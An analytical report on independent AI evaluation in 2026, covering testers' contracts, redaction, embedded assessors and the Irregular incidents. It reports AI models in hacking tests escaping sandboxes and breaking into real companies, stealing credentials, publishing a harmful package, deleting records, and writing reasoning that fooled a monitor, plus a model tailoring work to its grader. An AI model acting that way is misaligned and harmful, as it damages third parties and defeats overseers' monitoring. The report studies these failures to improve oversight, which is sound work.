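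The excerpts do not state who owns the tester's work. Either the tester keeps the right to use it, or OpenAI "licenses back" that right. A license back makes sense only if OpenAI owns the work, so it presumably does under some agreements. In both cases the tester may use the work for research, academic publication or education, but not commercially. If a firm designs a new test during an engagement and the test counts as part of the work, the firm may not be free to sell it to another developer.

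OpenAI's broad definition of confidential information covers the terms of the agreement, the tester's own work and whatever the tester learns about the company's business and technology. It also covers unreleased models, their outputs and anything the tester discovers by using them. A model, or an individual version of one, counts as unreleased if the public does not have it on the date the tester proposes to publish. Results from an early version can therefore stay confidential after OpenAI has released a later one.

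This matters because testers often find the faults in early versions. For example, SecureBio found weak refusals of dangerous DNA requests in a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that never reached the public. If its contract resembled these excerpts, SecureBio needed OpenAI's permission to publish this finding, its most useful one, and evidently got it.

Finally, a supplier must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. OpenAI says it reviews these texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not limit it to those grounds. The clause also sets no deadline for an answer, so OpenAI could block a report by not replying.

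The "Researcher" clause is more generous.

| What the tester wants to publish | Under the "Supplier" clauses | Under the "Researcher" clause |
|---|---|---|
| Results from an unreleased model | Only with OpenAI's written permission | Only with written approval, although confidentiality ends after two years for anything that is not a trade secret |
| Results from the public version | Only with written approval | No approval needed for noncommercial research |
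| Information that was already public, or that the tester already had | Not confidential | Not confidential |
| Information that a court demands | Not covered in the excerpts | Allowed, but the tester must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the case |

A supplier can publish almost nothing from an engagement without the developer's consent. It could run new tests on the released model outside the contract, provided it used nothing confidential, but the public would already be using the model by then.

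OpenAI has often given consent, and cites as examples the reports by METR and Irregular on GPT-5 and by Apollo Research on o1. METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted from its GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions.

### Pressures outside the contract

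A tester may have reasons to soften its report that don't appear in its contract. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so a testing firm that loses one of them as a client loses a large part of its market. The developer chooses the tester and can choose a different one next time without explaining why. Even a nonprofit that refuses payment needs access to the next model. A developer with the right to approve the text can also bargain over its wording. A tester who wants to stay on good terms with a client may, without lying, describe an ambiguous result a little more mildly.

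OpenAI says that it never makes payment depend on results and that some assessors decline payment. The rule prevents bonuses for favorable reports, but a firm that receives its full fee for a harsh report could still never get another contract. Declining payment is a better protection, but only a partial one. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies but still relies on them for free access to models. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest.

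A stronger reply is that critical reports have appeared. Most of the best-documented ones come from METR, however. They show that a tester who depends on a developer for access can criticize it, but they are weaker evidence about a tester who depends on it for income. Paid testers have reported some unfavorable findings too. For example, Gray Swan ranked a sponsor's model last, and Irregular issued a warning about GPT-6 Astra. But a report that a model is very good at hacking may help to advertise it. A paid tester who publicly called a client's safety argument inadequate would be much better evidence of independence.

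### METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic

METR has made that kind of criticism without being paid. Between March and November 2026, it published at least four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For the earliest, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers and found the evidence generally clear.

The May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR considered too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence,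 including its own tests of the model.

METR published this review alongside an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. Readers can compare the two and see what changed after the company responded. Publishing both versions is an easy way to protect against quiet pressure, and any tester whose contract allows it could do the same.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing. METR made small changes to wording and methods after Anthropic's feedback but did not change its conclusions. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight.

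METR's assessment in November was much more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

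With this access, METR could compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

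Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to two or how uncertain the company was. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR was able to say so publicly, but its review appeared about three months after the report it corrected.

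The public cannot check METR's own findings nearly as well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether important findings depended on it. METR also included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

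METR's headline estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders can dispute the benchmark analysis behind that estimate, which gave 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, but they have to trust METR's judgment about much of the rest. METR says that many of the redacted items had several plausible interpretations, and other scientists would most want to see that kind of evidence for themselves.

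The two autumn reviews suggest a trade-off between how much testers can see and how much they can publish. Anthropic removed nothing from the lightweight review but most of the key evidence from the deep one. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but a trade-off would make sense, because testers who have read a company's secrets have more to report that the company wants to keep private.

### The access agreements of autumn 2026

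Anthropic and OpenAI both promised deeper access in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR will publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who use company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that standard, but people who work on a developer's premises with its equipment depend on that developer operationally to some extent.

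OpenAI announced its four agreements on November 16. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions of the work with the assessors' statements. All four tasks at least partly concern alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended.

| Assessor | Task | Terms made public |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
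| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training, and work on alignment, by analyzing the inside of the model | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will publish some of them |
| METR | Look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | METR sets the priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

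Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and desks. It must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

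These agreements clearly improve in one respect on the 2025 excerpts, in which the contract's own terms were confidential. Transluce may reveal what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls similar permissions "meta-transparency" rights. According to statements by Apollo quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable.

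Transluce takes disputes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee also receives the unredacted report, so Transluce can put a finding before people with authority over the company even if the public never sees it.

The most serious restriction concerns models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will test at least one of them but is not allowed to publish the results, so the public report will have to leave out the worst behavior if it appears in one of these models.

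OpenAI also restricts what assessors can do with information from its employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

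Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said interviews matter because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, the phrase OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used in September.

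By early December, the limits were already affecting the work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The new rights at least let Apollo disclose the change while the pilot was still under way.

Goodfire is the hardest to describe as independent. Mowshowitz says its assignment looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal may indicate independence, but a company that might one day sell itself to the developer it assesses has a much larger financial interest than any testing fee would create.

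### The dismissals at OpenAI

Talking to an evaluator may also be risky for employees. On October 9, 2026, five weeks before it announced the agreements, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press covered both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI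 had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a genuine rule in a way that frightens other staff. Without seeing the messages and the policies, outsiders cannot tell whether the punishment was fair.

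The effect on evaluators depends only partly on who is right. If employees are unsure what they may say, the cautious ones will say less, and evaluators will not know what they missed. A list of approved employees could help, because people on it would know they may talk, but it may make everyone else more reluctant.

### What would make testers more independent

In the 2026 cases, developers' control over access and publication caused more trouble than their payments did. METR and Transluce took no payment but still faced restrictions on what they could publish. Changing only who pays would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

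**Pooled or public funding** would mainly help testing firms that need fees to survive. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent board could hire the testers. This would not be expensive. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's time, a little over half a working year. Assuming a skilled evaluator costs $400,000 a year with overheads, that comes to about $210,000. Four such assessments a year at each of four developers would cost roughly $3.4 million, plus computing. The board would need protection from the companies that finance it, or it would have the same conflict of interest as testers paid directly by developers.

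Public funding frees testers from relying on the developer's fee but does not guarantee them access. The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government funds, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking in six hours of expert red teaming. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A government would have to give its testers a legal right to test the finished system as well as a budget, which taxpayers would fund.

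If a regulator or an independent body picked the tester from a list of qualified organizations, the developer could no longer choose its own, and a testing firm would gain little by pleasing its current client. Whoever assigned the tester would also have to take over the security and conflict checks that OpenAI now makes on Transluce's staff. The main drawback is that a newly assigned team would know less about the company's systems and would need time to learn them. The benefit would also be small at first, because few organizations can do this work and the same ones would keep returning to the same developers.

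Protected publication rights would cost the least money and seem the most useful now. A contract could list the permitted grounds for redaction, set a deadline for the developer's answer and always let the tester say what is missing. Apollo and Transluce already have some of these terms. Contracts could also let someone outside the company decide disputed redactions, since Transluce's appeals currently end with a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

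Developers have legitimate reasons to delay some reports. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI issued for assessors in September include time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable for a working jailbreak, provided it has a limit. The larger risk is that developers who lose control over publication will give testers less access. Stronger rights to publish would therefore work best alongside a legal duty to provide access.

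Auditor standards would make assessments easier to compare. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers could then see how much access the team behind a reassuring report had. Drawing on auditing practice in other high-stakes industries, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) goes further and proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims. Compliance would take staff time, which is scarcest at small organizations.

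Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, doubts that the field is ready for this kind of audit. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify cleanly. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants broadly agree on what counts as revenue, but researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control.

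Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Cotra concedes that evaluators cannot publish everything, and that METR's own report on an incident at OpenAI described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Developers would also have to give up some commercial secrets. Six weeks after Cotra's essay appeared, Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence to avoid revealing such secrets.

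## What went wrong when one vendor's tests reached real companies?

In 2026, AI models taking hacking tests at Irregular, an outside vendor, broke into the systems of real companies that had no part in the tests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, all clients of Irregular, each disclosed at least one case. The test machines were not supposed to have internet access. In Anthropic's cases, which are the best documented, the developer and the vendor both believed the machines had no access, and neither checked carefully enough.

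### The disclosures, July to September

The summer's first disclosure involved a different kind of failure, in an evaluation that OpenAI ran without a vendor. On July 21, the company announced that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data.

The news led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search and halted all such tests on July 23, and had found three incidents by the next day. It searched 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Six runs, all using Irregular's environments, had led to break-ins. In each, the model was playing capture-the-flag, an exercise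 in which it must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

Four of the six runs hit the same company. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from it and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

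Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organizations on July 27. The two organizations it reached had not noticed anything. On July 29 Irregular told OpenAI that the same thing had happened with its models, and OpenAI (2026) made this public on August 4. Meta disclosed its own case a day later. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Irregular as calling Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue".

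Google confirmed its case on September 18. Its Gemini models had entered three companies' servers during a test by Irregular in May, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). Google said the model withdrew each time after working out that the company was real, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Willison (2026).

By then Anthropic had found a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into outside systems in January 2026. Anthropic said in September that its first search had missed a batch of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR.

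| Developer | When the runs took place | When the developer disclosed them | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, and from April | July 30 and September | Four incidents in seven runs |
| OpenAI | Not stated | August 4 | An attack on one website |
| Meta | Not stated | August 5 | An attack on one outside service |
| Google | May 2026 | September 18 | Break-ins at three companies |

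These figures add up to about nine organizations, not counting most of the systems that installed the software package. The true number may be lower, because Irregular says models from several customers attacked the same site.

### Where the handover failed

Irregular built the test environments. Anthropic supplied the models and wrote the prompt. It also decided to switch off its usual safeguards against hacking so that the tests would measure what the models could do. Each company therefore relied on the other for something it could not see itself.

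Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic calls this a "misunderstanding" with its partner, Irregular, in one place and a "misconfiguration" in another. A written specification would have helped if the companies had different ideas of the setup, but if both wanted the connection closed and somebody set it up wrongly, they needed to test it. A misunderstanding is plausible because Irregular sometimes allows internet access on purpose, but the firm says this access was unintentional.

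The prompt falsely said that Claude had no internet access, which made matters worse because a model that believes this has a reason to treat every system it finds as part of the exercise. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look. Irregular says the instructions in its scenario gave the target's internal addresses, but that did not forbid Claude from trying others. In two of the three incidents disclosed in July, Claude looked elsewhere after it had trouble reaching the simulated target.

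The company that Opus 4.7 attacked had the same name as Irregular's fictional target. Irregular normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to a real business, but the real website was little known and the check missed it. The coincidence would have been harmless on a machine without internet access. The open connection was the more serious fault, because it also led to break-ins at companies whose names did not appear in the test.

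Nobody was watching the runs closely enough to step in. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours, so an early alert would have left plenty of time to stop it. Anthropic says that live monitoring would have exposed the problem sooner and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. It concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment, and generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward.

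The UK AI Security Institute had a related problem that summer but found it sooner than Anthropic, which did not notice the runs at Irregular for months. In a test that began on July 25, the institute deliberately gave models internet access but did not clearly tell them how they could use it. Some of them took unauthorized actions on outside services. According to OpenAI, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

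Public accounts differ on who was responsible. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. The AI Incident Database lists Irregular as the "deployer" in the Opus 4.7 case. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular has said which of them should have made the final check before a run, and I suspect neither had clearly taken on the job.

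### The models' part in it

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims. It withdrew that judgment in September, saying it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which Anthropic had not mentioned in July.

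In some experiments, Anthropic changed what a model had seen and restarted it partway through an incident. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A clearer prompt might therefore have prevented the most damaging incident. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Stronger hints that it was on the real internet made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

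Newer models did better in a simulated version of the test, but not well enough to make isolation unnecessary. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that the simulation software actively tried to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

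### How many transcripts would someone have had to read?

If Anthropic had read a random share *s* of the 141,006 transcripts, each of the six bad runs would have had a 1 − *s* chance of being missed. The chance of missing all six would have been (1 − *s*)^6, so the chance of seeing at least one would have been 1 − (1 − *s*)^6.

| Share of transcripts read | Number read | Chance of seeing at least one of the six |
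|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,400 | 6% |
| 10% | about 14,100 | 47% |
| 25% | about 35,300 | 82% |
| 39% | about 55,000 | 95% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the reader recognizes every bad run. The trouble usually started after hundreds of turns, in a record full of simulated attacks. If readers miss half of the bad runs they see, reading 10% of the transcripts gives only a 26% chance of catching at least one. But one catch would probably have been enough, because it would have given Anthropic a reason to search all the transcripts.

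Reading all 141,006 transcripts would have missed the January incident, because its transcript was not among them. If it had been, there would have been seven bad runs, and the chance of a random sample including at least one would have risen only slightly, to 7% for a 1% sample and 52% for a 10% sample.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic used software to scan about 481 million transcripts, far more than people could read, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that had such signs. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar severity.

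Monitoring software can also be misled. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors, which reviews records after the event, would have caught the incidents. The monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case, flagging only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%.

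Checking the environment beforehand would have taken much less work than any of this. Break-ins were rare, but the connection was presumably open throughout the affected tests, so a single attempt to load an outside website from a test machine might have revealed it. Irregular's estimate that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations covers only those in which models misused the connection, so the share in which they had one could be higher.

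Any traffic to a public address from a machine that was not supposed to be online should have raised an alarm. Irregular points to the difficulty of telling permitted attacks from forbidden ones, but that is a weak excuse here.

### Irregular's account and its critics

On August 7, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular had declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients. A week later, Irregular published its own account, which focused on the scenario with the matching name. It argued that its customers' disclosures all concerned one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". It also said that the website lacked several common protections, so most leading models could have broken into it easily.

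Irregular still gave no total, instead using words like "several" and "a handful", according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. He also noticed that Irregular gave three explanations for the matching name: human oversight, an obscure website, and the possibility that someone registers a matching domain after the firm has built a test. Irregular proposed rechecking names before each run, among other remedies, but this would directly address only the last explanation.

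Irregular's account is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. Irregular says the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may have meant only the matching name, but in that case its account leaves two of the three incidents largely unexplained. This matters because Irregular said it had disabled "the affected evaluation", and disabling one scenario would not make the others safe.

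The missing total mattered because Irregular's post suggested that the list of customers was complete. Irregular said it had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not confirm its case until five weeks later. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* had noted in August that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer. Irregular may not have known about the Gemini runs when it wrote the post, but TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* reports that Google kept the incidents quiet for months.

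Some of the criticism was unfair. The Record reported that Irregular had not said whether anyone had notified the affected third parties, but Irregular's post says it made sure they were notified. The post also gives the 1-in-10,000 estimate but not the number of simulations, so readers can't turn the rate into a count.

Irregular had good reasons to withhold some details, since it owes its customers confidentiality and the attacked sites might still have been vulnerable. Publishing only the number of incidents and affected organizations would not have broken that confidentiality or exposed those sites. The UK institute's report shows that a fuller account was possible. According to The Record, the institute named the models, described each type of incident, said when the incidents were detected and committed to an independent review.

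### Why one fault reached four developers

A testing firm can build an environment once and run several developers' models in it. This saves money and makes the scores easier to compare, but any fault in the environment affects every client.

When developers share a test builder, a faulty test is less likely, but any fault affects all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each builder has a 5% chance of leaving a test connected to the internet. If four developers each use a different builder, and the builders' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one developer has a faulty test is about 19%, and the chance that all four do is 1 in 160,000. If the four share one builder, both chances are 5%.

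A shared vendor can also spread a warning quickly. Irregular alerted OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and OpenAI might otherwise have taken much longer to find its own case. But clients depend on the vendor for such warnings, because only the vendor can see all their results, and confidentiality terms may prevent them from sharing results with each other. If Irregular or Google knew about the May break-ins before July, a prompt warning might have led the other developers to check their runs sooner.

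Anthropic also found various misconfigurations in its recent internal evaluations that models had exploited, though none had led to a break-in to outside systems. METR (2026) said in an August 31 security update that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### New rules for outside testers

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and Irregular disabled the affected test. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of third-party tests, handles requests for internet access and decides when to stop a run.

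On August 31 Anthropic announced that outside testing had resumed under a set of practices. It had asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to these practices, and said it was also following them internally. The table lists them alongside the measures Irregular announced.

| What went wrong | Anthropic's practice for partners | Irregular's measure |
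|---|---|---|
| The test machines were online | No internet access by default, and a check before every evaluation | New setup protocols, and a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with customers |
| The prompt made a false claim and set no limits | State the permitted targets, actions and network limits as instructions | Covered only by the new agreement process |
| A fictional name matched a real domain | No specific rule | Recheck names before each run |
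| The model couldn't reach its simulated target | Confirm that the challenge has a solution | None announced |
| Nobody intervened during the run | Monitor continuously, and end the run and alert a person if the model goes out of bounds | More layers of detection and much more manual review |

Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If the machine turns out to be online, the second statement is false, but the first still applies.

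Anthropic also wants partners to let the model look for a way out of the test environment before the real evaluation begins. The model must report any escape and stop. People would supervise it closely, ideally with a second sealed environment around the first. This could catch faults a human reviewer would miss.

These practices leave most of the checking to the partner, which is a weakness because the original failure came partly from each company trusting the other's work. I would prefer a short joint check before the first run, in which the developer and the vendor both confirm that the connection is closed and sign off on the scope. Developers would also need to allow time for it. Irregular usually has two or three days for its tests, and a tester in a hurry is likely to skip safety checks that don't affect the results.

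The monitoring rule could also be more specific. Anthropic tells partners to watch the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. But Anthropic later found that Mythos 5's reasoning had misled a monitor, which suggests that at least one monitor should never see the reasoning.

Irregular has promised a white paper on safe hacking tests, and OpenAI said it would contribute to the paper. In August, Irregular gave no publication date.

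### METR's investigation and the European Commission

In September Anthropic said it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. While preparing for the investigation, Anthropic found the missing transcripts. METR gets wide access to transcripts and can talk to Anthropic employees, who may share confidential information. In its summary of the terms, Anthropic mentions no equivalent access to Irregular's staff or records, so METR may learn much more about the developer's side of the handover than the vendor's. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues was separate from this investigation.

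Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the European Commission's AI Office had sent requests for information to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. It is asking Anthropic about the break-ins during Irregular's tests and OpenAI about the Hugging Face case, with questions on security, external evaluation and how model use is monitored.

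In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could begin that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article also includes a spokesperson's statement that the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

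The Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers disputed whether it covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission takes that view, a developer could be liable for a test environment that its vendor built, which would give the developer a strong reason to inspect that environment.

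## Why do developers buy some evaluation work and keep the rest in-house?

Outside testing costs developers money, takes up staff time and requires them to share some confidential information. It can also create new dangers, as the break-ins during Irregular's tests showed. Developers keep buying it mainly because they need many skills too rarely, or too briefly, to justify hiring permanent staff. They also buy it for credibility, which their own employees can't provide, and sometimes because a regulator expects it.

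### What outsiders can supply

Ahmad and colleagues list regional politics, local culture, law and medicine among the subjects on which OpenAI has needed outside help. To cover all 26 fields in its call for network members with permanent staff, OpenAI would need dozens of specialists, many of whom would have little to do between releases. Developers also need people who know a region as well as its language, because a Spanish speaker from Madrid may miss an insult that is common only in Peru.

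Demand for testing also peaks in the weeks before a release. A testing firm can move from one developer's model to the next, while extra staff at a single developer would have to wait for its next launch. Sharing firms works less well when several developers release models in the same month, because the few qualified firms have to serve them all at once.

A developer can't produce credibility in-house, however much it spends. Even if an employee and an outsider run the same test and get the same score, readers have more reason to doubt the employee. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) similarly argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. It also warns that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended, a problem that using an independent tester doesn't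 fix.

### What the rules require

The EU's rules create the clearest legal demand for outside evaluation. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers that sign it to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most capable models. A developer is exempt if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment. It is also exempt if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

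An evaluator counts as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions freely. A single fee probably doesn't make an evaluator financially dependent, but a firm that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet the definition. Contract workers who write prompts to a developer's specification almost certainly wouldn't meet it. The code therefore creates demand for testing firms but little for data vendors or expert networks.

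The code also gives at least 20 business days as a suitable testing period for most risks and methods. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 weekdays from first access to final report, and Irregular usually has two or three days. Firms with ready-made tests need less time, since the 20 days include time to design or adapt tests. Even so, if the period were applied strictly, developers would have to share models much earlier than many do now.

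California's SB 53 requires less. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that involved none could comply by saying so.

Other states have gone further. Illinois will require yearly audits, and California has passed two more laws to set standards for AI auditors and register them, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. But an audit may only check whether a company follows its own safety procedures. A provision that the Massachusetts Senate passed in July would require independent evaluators to test the models themselves. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require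 independent AI evals*, reports that the Senate was still negotiating the provision with the House in early December and that it will lapse unless both chambers agree by January 5.

### Why other work stays inside

Some tests need more computing power than an outside firm has, so OpenAI retrained gpt-oss itself and asked outsiders only to review the work. Other tests require access to a model during training. In February 2026, partway through training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was learning to tailor its work to whatever graded it. Staff undid three days of training and changed the tasks that caused the behavior.

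A testing firm that received the finished model might have found the same habit, but by then removing it would have taken far more than three days. Anthropic's staff also reviewed the training tasks. During a month-long freeze in the spring, they flagged more than 10% of the task sets then in use as broken, easy to cheat on or otherwise faulty. Outsiders can do some of this work, as METR and Goodfire are starting to do at OpenAI, but they need access much like an employee's.

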